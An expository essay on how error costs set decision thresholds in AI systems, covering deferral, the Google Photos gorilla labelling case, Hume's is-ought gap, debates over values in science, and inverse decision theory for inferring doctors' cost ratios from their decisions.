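# Whether AI Systems Can Infer the Costs of Their Own Errors, and the Limits of Learning Value from Data

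## What an error costs and how costs shape a decision

A system that decides on incomplete information will make some errors, and they will rarely all be equally bad. A cancer screening program usually does more harm by missing a tumor than by calling a healthy person back for a second scan. Whoever builds an AI system for such work has to set how heavily each kind of error counts, and the system then uses those weights to make its decisions. Often nobody chooses the weights deliberately. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) points out that most standard classification algorithms only minimize the number of errors, which amounts to assuming that all errors cost the same.

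Could a machine work out for itself how to weight its errors, using data about the world or about people? The answer depends partly on ethics and partly on what data can reveal. Both parts are easier to follow once we know how costs turn a probability into a decision, and the arithmetic for that is not in dispute.

### A referral decision

Suppose a system uses a patient's symptoms and records to estimate the probability, p, that the patient needs emergency care. It must then decide whether to refer the patient to an emergency department. A false positive is a referral for a patient who does not need emergency care, and a false negative is a failure to refer one who does.

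A loss function is a rule that assigns a cost to each combination of what the system decided and what was true. We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing, and write c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a false negative. The cost ratio is c_FN divided by c_FP, so a ratio of 10 means that one missed emergency is as bad as ten unnecessary referrals. Costs can be measured in money, hours of waiting, severity of illness or other units.

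The system does not know which patients need care. It has only p, so it has to compare expected costs, meaning each cost multiplied by the probability of incurring it. A referral is a mistake only if the patient did not need it, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of referring is (1 − p) × c_FP. By the same reasoning the expected cost of not referring is p × c_FN. The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, takes as the starting point, is to choose whichever option has the lower expected cost. The system should therefore refer when

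(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), or

p ≥ p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The decision threshold, p*, is the probability at or above which acting has the lower expected cost. Dividing the numerator and denominator by c_FP shows that p* equals 1 / (1 + cost ratio). The example below applies three cost ratios to a patient with a 15% chance of needing emergency care, counting an unnecessary referral as one unit of cost.

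| Cost ratio | Decision threshold | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of not referring | Decision at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Do not refer |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Do not refer |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.85 | 1.50 | Refer |

The patient and the medical evidence are the same in every row. The decision flips at a cost ratio of about 5.7 (0.85 divided by 0.15). Two doctors who agree about the risk can still disagree about the referral if their ratios fall on opposite sides of it. In the last row, the system refers someone who is probably fine. Elkan regards this as the essence of cost-sensitive decisions and gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

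The threshold falls more slowly as the ratio rises. Raising the ratio from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold by 33 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 10 lowers it by fewer than 8. Using the wrong ratio changes the decision only for patients whose probabilities lie between the threshold in use and the right one. This also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 15% of the patients given a probability of 15% need emergency care. If the probabilities are badly calibrated, a system can have exactly the right costs and still refer the wrong people.

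### Why only one number matters

Correct decisions are not really free. A patient whom the system rightly refers is still ill, and still goes through treatment. A fuller loss function for the referral example would have four entries, which researchers usually arrange as a two-by-two cost matrix:

| | Patient does not need care | Patient needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refer | 0 | 12 |
| Refer | 1 | 2 |

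The threshold for this matrix is still 0.091. A patient who needs care incurs a cost of at least 2 whatever the system does, so that 2 does not affect the decision. The threshold depends only on the extra cost of deciding wrongly, which is 12 − 2 = 10 for a patient who needs care and 1 − 0 = 1 for a patient who does not. Ling and Sheng state the general rule that adding a constant to a column of the matrix leaves every decision unchanged. Multiplying all four entries by the same positive number also changes no decision, because it only changes the unit. Subtraction removes two of the four numbers and the choice of unit removes a third, so only one number remains to be specified.

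*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves the same result in a convenient form. It shows that a matrix of this kind ranks decision rules the same way as one in which a false positive costs c, a false negative costs 1 − c and correct decisions cost nothing. The decision threshold is then c. The paper's running example, an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, is close to the one here.

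The result requires only that a wrong decision be worse than a right one in each column. If an unnecessary referral were no worse than staying at home, the best policy would be to refer everybody, whatever the probabilities.

Reducing costs to a single ratio mostly helps a machine trying to learn them, because it has only one number to find. But the ratio leaves out a good deal, as a well-known dataset of German loan applicants illustrates. Its cost matrix assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan objects that this is incoherent. Turning an applicant away has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant was, so both entries for refusal should be equal, and the profit on a good loan should appear as a gain. The true difference between a bank that has one case of each of the four outcomes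 and a bank that makes four good loans is 8, but the published matrix gives 6. Yet both the published matrix and the corrected one lead the bank to refuse a loan at the same probability of default, one in six. Someone who saw only the bank's decisions could not tell which matrix it was using.

The ratio between the costs of two errors can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card payment example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the amount of the payment, while refusing a legitimate one costs it about $20 in customer annoyance plus a 2% fee. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains it $20. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. Similarly, an unneeded trip to hospital may be much worse for a frail person who lives alone than for a healthy adult who lives next door to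 the hospital, and a loss function that captures this needs a ratio for each kind of patient.

### Deferral as a third action

So far the system has had to decide, but in practice it could also pass the case to a nurse or doctor, which is called deferral. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a physician with a similar three-way choice: withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. The test is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between the two thresholds. In machine learning the idea is called a reject option, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work from 1970.

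Suppose that deferral costs d, which covers the clinician's time and the delay, and for now that the clinician always gets the answer right. Deferring costs less than leaving the patient at home when d is less than p × c_FN, that is, when p is above d / c_FN. It costs less than referring when d is less than (1 − p) × c_FP, that is, when p is below 1 − d / c_FP. The system should defer when p is between those two values. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) derives these thresholds for a diagnostic workflow and gives an example in which a review costs 1, a false positive 5 and a false negative 20. The system then defers when p is between 0.05 and 0.8. Because a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm, the system needs to be 95% sure before it dismisses a patient but only 80% sure before it refers one.

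With those costs, a patient at 15% has an expected cost of 3 if the system does not refer, 4.25 if it does, and 1 if it defers. Without the option to defer, the threshold for referral would be 0.2, where both actions have an expected cost of 4. For any other patient, the better of the two actions has a lower expected cost, so deferring is never worthwhile if a review costs more than 4. When the two kinds of error cost the same, the band of probabilities in which the system defers is symmetrical around 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this case, known as Chow's rule. If an error costs 1 and a deferral costs 0.2, the system defers whenever the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

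Reviewers make mistakes, so the cost of deferral has to include the expected cost of those mistakes. If the clinician gets one patient in ten wrong in either direction, deferring the patient at 15% costs 1.725 instead of 1. Deferral is still the best choice here, but it might not be with a less reliable reviewer or a more costly review. The costs of errors still have to be set, because the cost of deferral depends on them.

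Those costs strongly affect how much work deferral creates. Cui and colleagues simulated the workflow on a heart disease dataset, holding the cost of a review at 1 and letting a false negative cost between 2 and 10 times as much as a false positive. The lowest-cost policies sent roughly 28% to 43% of patients for review when a false positive cost 4, and 60% to 71% when it cost 12.

A system may also have reason to defer because its probability estimate is unreliable. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. For an unfamiliar case, the calculation above is unreliable because p is. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, the statistical uncertainty in p, in a system for allocating donated kidneys. The system acts only when a 99% confidence interval for the probability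 lies wholly on one side of the threshold. It applies this test with two simple models and defers if neither result supports an action or if the two results support opposite actions. It deferred 6.5% of 21,574 test cases, with a more complex model standing in for the human reviewer.

### Fact, value and action

The kidney system also illustrates how cost ratios usually come from people's judgment rather than from data. In the United States, donated kidneys are offered to patients in a fixed order of priority, and nearly 30% of those recovered from deceased donors are never transplanted. The system flags kidneys that look hard to place so that staff can consider offering them out of order. Flagging a kidney that would have found a recipient easily is unfair to the patients it bypasses, while failing to flag one that is hard to place may let it go to waste. Pollack and colleagues assign the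 unfair bypass a cost of 0.5 and the possible waste a cost of 1. With this cost ratio of 2, the system favors an out-of-order offer when the chance that a kidney will be hard to place exceeds one in three. The researchers based the probabilities on seven years of transplant records, but they chose the 0.5 themselves, present it as an adjustable preference, and plot results for other values.

Asking whether a machine could have found that number runs together three questions that are better kept apart.

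The consequences of an error are a matter of fact. Records and experiments can show, at least in principle, how many kidneys go to waste after a missed flag or how many patients die after a missed referral.

How bad those consequences are, and for whom, is a matter of value. The harm of a missed referral falls mainly on the patient, while much of the harm of an unnecessary one may fall on other people in the waiting room. Weighing the two requires a judgment about fairness. Rudner similarly argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how strong the evidence must be before a scientist accepts a hypothesis depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. One reply is that a scientist can report a probability and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. That reply would apply to a triage system that only displayed "15%", but not to one that has to decide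 whether to refer the patient.

A system may not act on the cost ratio it gives. It might rate a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral and still not refer the patient with a 15% chance of an emergency. That decision would fit a ratio below 5.7. Researchers can look for such gaps in language models by giving them triage cases.

In most AI systems, a designer decides in advance what outcomes are worth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell calls this the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. The objective may be a loss function, as in the referral example, or a reward function, which assigns a value to each situation or action. With a reward function, the machine tries to collect high reward over time. Russell thinks this approach fails outside artificial settings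 because people can rarely write down their objectives completely and correctly. His example is medical treatment, where the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers are all relevant to the choice, but nobody knows them at the start of a case.

His alternative is a machine that begins uncertain about what people want and treats human behavior as the ultimate source of information about it. Behavior can mean single decisions, such as a doctor's choices about whom to refer, or a long course of action toward a goal. An observer might estimate a cost ratio from the doctor's choices. People can also state preferences directly, by rating outcomes or choosing between them. Language models can learn from text as well, much of which concerns what people regret, forgive and punish. There are also records of what happened to past patients, with labels showing who turned out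 to need care.

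## Why facts and labelled data do not settle the costs

Records of past patients are an obvious place to look for a cost ratio, because what happened to those patients does not depend on anyone's opinion about referrals. Suppose a hospital gives the triage system unlimited records, each describing a patient on arrival and labelled with whether that patient turned out to need emergency care.

### What unlimited labels can determine

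The system can calculate what fraction of patients with the same description needed care. As the number of records grows, this fraction settles at a fixed value, say 15%. The value is usually not 0% or 100%, because patients who look identical on arrival can have different outcomes. So labels can supply at most the probability of each outcome for each description.

*Misaligned by Design*, a 2025 paper by the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues, makes the same separation in a formal model of how people train classifiers. It represents unlimited data as a probability distribution over descriptions and outcomes, and the designer's preferences as a separate function that assigns a value to each combination of action and outcome. Because the data contain no actions, they do not constrain that function.

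Suppose two designers receive the same records. One thinks a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral are equally bad, and the other thinks a missed emergency is ten times as bad. Both learn that patients with a certain description have a 15% chance of needing care. As in the earlier referral example, the equal-cost designer should build a system that refers none of these patients, and the ten-to-one designer should build one that refers them all. Out of 1,000 such patients, the first system would miss 150 emergencies and the second would make 850 unnecessary referrals. Each designer is right by their own costs and would regard the other's system as much worse. If the next patient turns out to need care, that favors neither designer, because both gave this a 15% chance.

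Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a system starts by treating ratios of 1 and 10 as equally likely to be right. For each new record, it multiplies the probability of each ratio by how likely that record would be if that ratio were right. But the chance that a patient with chest pain needs care is the same whichever ratio is right. The system therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the odds between the two ratios are still one to one after a million records.

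Better information about each patient can still reduce the disagreement. If a new blood test separated the 150 patients who need care from the 850 who do not, both designers would refer the 150 and send the others home. The cost ratio matters only where uncertainty remains, so a hospital that cannot agree on a ratio may benefit from paying for the test. More records of the old kind would not reduce the disagreement, because they would only make the 15% estimate more precise.

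More detailed labels also help up to a point. The records could state how many patients died after a missed referral, how long other people waited because of unnecessary referrals, and how much money was spent. With enough of these records and careful causal analysis, the system could predict the consequences of each policy in deaths, hours and dollars. It would still need an exchange rate between them. If the hospital cared only about dollars, the system could calculate the ratio from the accounts, but the hospital would have had to decide on some other basis to care only about dollars.

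Hospital records may also contain evidence of how doctors weigh errors, because doctors decided whom to test and whom to admit. A system that learns from those decisions is learning from the doctors' values.

### Leaving the costs out

A designer can stay neutral about costs by leaving them out if the system only estimates probabilities. Once the system has to act, it needs a decision threshold, and any threshold corresponds to some cost ratio, even if the designer never specified one.

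Classifiers usually pick the most probable label. With two possible outcomes, that means a threshold of 0.5, which implies a cost ratio of 1. A simulation in a university course text, *First connection with machine learning*, shows how expensive this default can be. A conventional classifier and a cost-aware predictor each made 100,000 decisions about components from a production line. The conventional classifier was right 87.4% of the time, and the cost-aware predictor only 72.7%. Yet the conventional classifier lost 26,033 units because its mistakes were more expensive, while the cost-aware predictor gained 10,086.

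Designers can also set an unequal cost ratio without meaning to. When one outcome is rare, engineers often rebalance the training data so that both outcomes have the same total weight. In the chest X-rays that Autor and colleagues used for training, about 0.3% showed pneumonia. Giving those cases as much total weight as all the others would have the same effect on decisions as treating a missed case as about 332 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer might do this only to help the model detect a rare disease, without considering whether that ratio is right.

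### The Google Photos case

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which labelled users' pictures by what it recognized in them. About two months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend as "gorillas". Google apologized. Google executive Yonatan Zunger told Alciné that the mistake was high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

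Google's staff evidently had in mind a list of bugs they never wanted to see, which is a rough ranking of errors by cost. The app had also tagged dogs as horses, and ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) quotes Zunger as saying that it had labelled people of all races as dogs. Software that only counts errors treats these mistakes and the gorilla label alike. The gorilla label did more harm because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, and a photograph correctly labelled "person" contains none of that history.

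Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses the case to show what goes wrong when a designer applies an objective suited to perception to a system that acts. A system that only perceives should be as accurate and well calibrated as possible, reporting, for example, a 70% probability of a Norfolk terrier and a 30% probability of a Norwich terrier. Posting a label on somebody's photo is an action with consequences, so it needs a loss function. Russell thinks it almost certain that Google's algorithm minimized a loss function in which every error had the same cost. On that assumption, mistaking a person for a gorilla counted as no worse than mistaking one terrier for the other, which was plainly not what Google or its users believed. Russell adds that thousands of possible labels create millions of possible confusions, each with its own cost. Google could hardly have specified all these costs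 in advance, and Russell would have preferred the system to treat them as uncertain.

Russell inferred the equal-cost assumption from how engineers normally build such systems, and acknowledged that it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. Two former Google employees gave The New York Times a different explanation (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). They said the company had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release.

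The two explanations are compatible, because a bad decision can come from a bad probability, a bad threshold or both. Suppose that wrongly calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as leaving a real gorilla without a label. The software should then apply the label only if it is at least 99.9% sure. This rule would have blocked many mistakes even in a poorly trained model, though not those where the model was both wrong and extremely confident. Better training data would have made the mistake rarer, but among hundreds of millions of users even a very rare mistake will happen to someone. Zunger promised work on both problems, through better recognition of dark-skinned faces and attention to which words need care in photos of people. More photos can help with recognizing faces, but somebody has to decide which words need care.

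In practice Google went much further than raising a threshold. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, while "baboon" and "orangutan" worked. Google confirmed that it was blocking the four terms. When The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023 with 44 images, searches for baboons and orangutans also failed, and lemurs were the only primates the app could find. Apple's photo app behaved similarly. Google has since brought its Gemini models into the search. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reports a complaint that the new search can no longer find text within pictures, but that does not show whether the block on primates is still in place.

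Blocking a label has the same effect as setting a threshold that no probability can reach. A Google spokesman defended the block to The New York Times by saying that the label's benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label, at least for a while, for a similar reason: people seldom need software to find a gorilla, and getting it wrong perpetuates a harmful stereotype. Both compared the costs of two errors without deriving the comparison from labelled images.

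### From "is" to "ought"

A system that had read enough history could learn about the racist insult behind the gorilla label and predict how people would react to it. To infer the cost of the error from these facts, it would also have to accept that humiliating people in this way is bad, and much worse than confusing two breeds of terrier.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and then move without comment to claims about what ought to be. He held that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer who introduces it should explain how it can follow from premises of an entirely different kind.

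In the referral decision, suppose that a patient has a 15% chance of needing emergency care, that one in twenty missed emergencies is fatal, and that each unnecessary referral makes other people wait longer. These facts do not imply that the system ought to refer the patient. That conclusion also requires a premise about how much waiting it is worth imposing to avoid a death, and more facts of the same kind do not supply one. Given such a premise, the facts determine whether the system should refer. Much of the decision therefore still depends on data, and Hume's point does not imply that one cost ratio is as good as any other.

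It also does not refute moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realists are right, there may be a fact about how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, or at least a range outside which any ratio is mistaken. A capable reasoner might discover it by looking for principles that explain clear cases, testing them against hard ones and dropping those that lead to contradictions, roughly as moral philosophers do. Some realists also hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, such as facts about what makes lives go well, in which case observation would be part of the evidence. Labels still would not be enough, because the system would need a reason to accept that damage to people's lives is what makes an error bad, and hospital records do not include one.

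This seems to be the best argument that a machine could find the right costs without taking them from anyone. It has two weaknesses. The first is that engineers could check a derived cost ratio only against other moral judgments, which are mostly human, whereas they can check a predicted diagnosis against what happened to the patient.

The second weakness is that a system could discover a moral fact without acting on it. Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and philosophers still disagree about whether a sincere moral judgment must bring some motivation with it. A triage system with a threshold of 0.5 could correctly conclude that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, but it would keep using 0.5 unless someone had connected that conclusion to the threshold. A philosopher who thinks that moral judgments always motivate could reply that the system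 has not made a real moral judgment, but its referrals would be the same either way. Nick Bostrom claimed more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and he thinks this could be true even if there are objective moral facts.

A designer could deliberately build a system that acts on its best estimate of the moral truth. Moral realism would then provide an objective for the machine. But the designer would have chosen that objective, and would have to trust the machine's moral reasoning in the cases where people could not check it.

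### Whether reporting a probability is enough

Philosophers of science have argued over a closely related question since the 1950s. In the 1930s and 1940s, many of them had tried to protect science from cultural and political bias. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that they separated how scientists come up with ideas from how they justify them, and held that justification should rest only on reason and evidence.

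Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that values enter at the stage of justification too. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, and no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore have judged the evidence strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The 5% significance level common in statistics is a choice of the same kind, since it sets how often a researcher is willing to reject a null hypothesis when it is true.

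In the terms used here, accepting a hypothesis is an action with a decision threshold, and the threshold depends on a cost ratio. Rudner thought that scientists who ignore the choice of threshold do not become more objective, because they still choose one, but haphazardly. Much the same is true of an engineer who leaves a classifier at its default threshold.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) rejected the premise that scientists accept hypotheses, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with very different stakes. For example, a doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey both need to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The doctor may need to be surer than the vet, so a single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" cannot serve them both. Jeffrey proposed that scientists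 instead report a probability, which the doctor and the vet can each combine with their own costs of error.

This is an attractive model for a medical AI system. A system that reported "15%" could serve both a city hospital with a crowded waiting room and a rural clinic two hours from the nearest surgeon, because each could apply its own ratio.

Rudner anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and so must still make a value judgment about whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. This is not very convincing as a point of logic, because a person can be 15% confident of rain without first accepting any hypothesis about their own confidence, and a neural network can output 0.15 without accepting anything. The argument is more convincing when applied to institutions. A hospital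 that installs the network accepts the hypothesis that the network's probabilities are reliable enough to use, and how much testing it should demand first depends on what would happen if they were not.

Labels raise a similar difficulty because they can depend on judgments about costs. Somebody decided which past patients counted as needing emergency care, including the man whose chest pain faded after an hour under observation. A radiologist who marks a faint shadow as pneumonia has also applied a threshold, perhaps a cautious one. A model trained on cautious labels will report higher probabilities, and the person reading "15%" may not know that the labellers' caution raised the number.

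Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele examines the formats in which advisers have to communicate and the difference between private and public decisions. A triage nurse who privately thinks a risk is between 10% and 30% faces a small version of this problem when a form offers only "low", "medium" and "high". The nurse has to consider whether it would be worse to overstate or understate the risk.

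These replies show that probabilities are less free of value judgments than Jeffrey hoped. They do not undermine the practical advice to estimate the probabilities first and apply the costs later, but a machine that makes the decision itself still needs a source for those costs.

### Training first and applying the costs afterwards

Machine learning engineers face a practical version of Jeffrey's question. If a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they can build the factor of 99 into the loss function, so that the model adjusts to it during training. Or they can train the model to estimate plain probabilities and apply the factor to its output. The first approach is common and seems the natural way to make a system reflect its designers' priorities.

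Autor and colleagues tested the two methods on chest X-rays. They trained some neural networks with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, and others without weights, whose predictions they then adjusted for the same 99 to 1 weighting. They trained each version five times and scored both by the weighted loss, which the weighted networks were trained to minimize. The unweighted networks did better, with an average loss of 0.749 against 0.805, about 7% lower. Their worst run (0.755) beat the weighted networks' best (0.796). The unweighted networks also scored about 6% higher on a measure of how useful the final classifications were.

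The same result held for other diseases and for everyday images. Adding the weights afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons. The improvement was 27% when the emphasized class was cats in a standard set of small pictures, but only 1.4% for infiltration, another finding on chest X-rays. The classifications themselves changed less, and for two of the X-ray findings they were no more useful on average than those from weighted training.

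Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks governed by the same loss function. The model has to learn how likely pneumonia is in each image, and it has to choose what to output given what it has learned. Weighting the loss gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning.

Their formula for the best weighted prediction shows why. If the true probability of pneumonia is q and the weight is 99, the weighted loss is lowest when the model outputs

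99q / (99q + 1 − q).

With the weights, the best output is 0.990 for an image with a 50% chance of pneumonia and 0.999 for one with a 90% chance. The two images are very different medically, but a model that learns to tell them apart barely changes its output and so gains little. Without weights, the best outputs are 0.5 and 0.9, and the model gains much more from learning the difference. Since training relies on these gains to improve a model, a loss function that shrinks them can cause the model to learn less. In an earlier experiment, Caplin, Martin and Marx also found that the loss function affects what a pneumonia model learns. Their networks responded to changes in the loss as a person would if learning took effort.

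This may not hold in every case. The gains from learning are flatter over most of the range but steeper at extreme probabilities, so Autor and colleagues allow that weighted training might be better where early learning is very easy. Their experiments also cover only image classification, not systems that take a series of actions over time.

Even so, the results suggest that Jeffrey's division of labor can be good engineering. It is also convenient, because a hospital can change its mind about costs without retraining anything. But the experiments do not suggest that a system can do without the costs. Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted networks before adjusting them, and these did significantly worse than the networks trained with weights. The cost ratio of 99 mattered a great deal, and the researchers chose it themselves as an example of what medical ethics might require. It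 implies a threshold of 1%. A hospital that preferred a ratio of 20 could keep the same trained network and raise the threshold to about 5%, but it could not derive that ratio from the X-rays.

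## Inferring error costs from single decisions

Doctors who read chest X-rays have to act as if they knew how much worse it is to miss a case of pneumonia than to raise a false alarm, although the X-rays cannot show whether it is 20 or 99 times as bad. When a doctor gives antibiotics to one patient and sends a slightly less worrying patient home, the two decisions reveal something about this cost ratio. An observer who sees enough such decisions might be able to infer the ratio without asking the doctor.

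Inverse decision theory is the study of how to infer costs from probabilities and observed decisions. It reverses ordinary decision theory, which uses probabilities and costs to work out what to do. Kalatu Davies wrote a doctoral thesis on it in 2005, and Richard Swartz, Davies and colleagues published *Inverse Decision Theory* in 2006. Both works deal with doctors who choose treatments based on a few yes-or-no tests. Laidlaw and Russell later worked out when the method can succeed and how many decisions it needs.

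### From a threshold to a ratio

A doctor who minimizes expected cost treats every patient whose risk is at or above the decision threshold, p*. An observer who knows each patient's risk can look for p* by sorting the patients by risk and seeing where the decisions switch. Since p* = 1 / (1 + cost ratio), the cost ratio is (1 − p*) / p*. A doctor who treats from 20% upward has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and so behaves as if one missed case were as bad as four needless treatments.

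With a limited number of patients, the observer can infer only a range for the ratio. Say the doctor sends home patients with risks of 4%, 11% and 18%, and treats patients with risks of 23%, 40% and 75%. The threshold must be above 18% and no higher than 23%, so the ratio is between about 3.3 and 4.6. This range depends only on the patients at 18% and 23%. Treating the patient at 75% shows only that the ratio is at least one third, and sending home the patient at 4% shows only that it is below 24.

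Laidlaw and Russell turn this into a theorem about how many decisions are enough. The observer wants an estimate of the threshold that is within ε of the true value, and accepts a probability δ of failing to get one. The number of decisions needed is then at most

log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε),

where log is the natural logarithm and p_c measures how densely patients cluster around the threshold. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and a band of risks two percentage points wide contains 2% of patients. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, p_c is 0.1.

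The proof uses two bands of risk, each of width ε, one just above the threshold and one just below it. The estimate is sure to be good enough once the observer has seen a patient in each band, because the doctor treats the patient in the upper band and not the one in the lower. Each new patient has a probability of at least p_c × ε of falling in each band, so the chance that m patients all miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. The formula gives an m large enough to make this chance at most δ/2 for each band.

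To find the threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the observer needs 185 decisions if p_c is 1 and 1,845 if it is 0.1. Halving the tolerated error ε doubles the number of decisions needed. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can avoid this 1/(p_c ε) growth, although a better one might reduce the constant factor.

A small error in the threshold can still produce a large error in the ratio. A threshold of 20%, give or take two percentage points, corresponds to a ratio between about 3.5 and 4.6. A threshold of 5% with the same margin corresponds to a ratio between about 13 and 32. So the ratio is hardest to measure when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, which is also when people are likely to care most about measuring it accurately.

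### Why easy decisions reveal nothing

If doctors knew for certain who was ill, no patient would be near the threshold and p_c would be zero. Doctors with any cost ratio would treat the ill patients and send the others home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this situation, for any estimation method, there is some true threshold that the method will get wrong by a substantial margin at least half the time, even with unlimited data.

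One example is a government deciding whether to quarantine a traveler during an outbreak. No government would quarantine someone who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision doesn't show whether the government puts public health or freedom of movement first. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, the government has to choose between the two.

This result was surprising because earlier researchers had expected uncertainty to make it harder to learn preferences from behavior. It also means that, in the hospital considered earlier, the better blood test that could prevent an argument over cost ratios would remove most of the evidence about what ratio the doctors were using.

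### When the doctor is wrong about the risk

Everything so far assumes that the doctor and the observer assign the same probabilities. If the doctor overestimates risk, and sees a true risk of 20% as 30%, the doctor's own threshold is 30% and the doctor's cost ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. The observer, who sees only that treatment starts at a true risk of 20%, still calculates a ratio of 4.

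Doctors with very different values could all treat patients from a true risk of 20% upward:

| What the doctor believes when the true risk is 20% | The doctor's actual cost ratio | Ratio the observer calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |

The doctor in the last row thinks the two errors are equally bad and is simply alarmist about risk.

The algebra is clearest in odds, the probability that the patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is not. Let R be the doctor's cost ratio, and suppose that the doctor's beliefs multiply the true odds, p / (1 − p), by some factor k. The doctor treats when k × p / (1 − p) is at least 1/R, or equivalently when p / (1 − p) is at least 1 / (k × R). The decisions therefore depend only on the product k × R. For the doctor who sees 20% as 30%, k is about 1.7 and R is about 2.3, and their product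 is 4. R is not identifiable in the statistical sense, because even unlimited data of this kind would determine only the product.

A system that inferred a ratio of 4 from the doctor's behavior and had accurate probabilities would treat patients whose risk is between 20% and 30%. The doctor would send those patients home if told their actual risk, so the system would have copied a factual mistake as though it were a value.

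An observer can infer more by finding out what the doctor believes, for instance by having the doctor write down an estimate of each patient's risk before deciding. If the doctor starts treating at a written risk of 30%, the ratio is 2.3 whatever the true risk was, provided the doctor reports honestly and acts on the reported number.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with simpler behavior. In signal detection theory, an early model of how people decide whether they have seen or heard something, a single criterion combines a person's prior beliefs with the costs of being wrong. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies movements such as throwing a ball toward a target. Someone who keeps throwing short may believe that targets tend to be close, or may be saving effort. The paper's method estimates beliefs and costs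 together and assigns a probability to each combination, so researchers can at least see when the data don't separate the two.

### Mistakes the method can handle

Some flawed decision makers still reveal their error costs. Laidlaw and Russell consider a doctor in a hectic emergency room who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. This doctor can look incoherent to an observer with the patients' full records. The doctor might send home a patient whose full record implies a 60% risk of a heart attack, which suggests that a missed heart attack is less than 0.7 times as costly as an unnecessary treatment, and then treat a patient at 5%, which suggests that it is at least 19 times as costly.

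An observer who knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate can recalculate each patient's risk from those two measurements. If the first patient's risk is then 15% and the second's is 25%, the decisions make sense, and the cost ratio is between 3 and 5.7. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the same formula as before gives the number of decisions needed, with p_c now describing the recalculated risks. Their one technical assumption is that a change in the cost ratio moves decisions in only one direction. For example, a doctor who becomes more worried about missed cases may treat additional patients but must not stop treating any.

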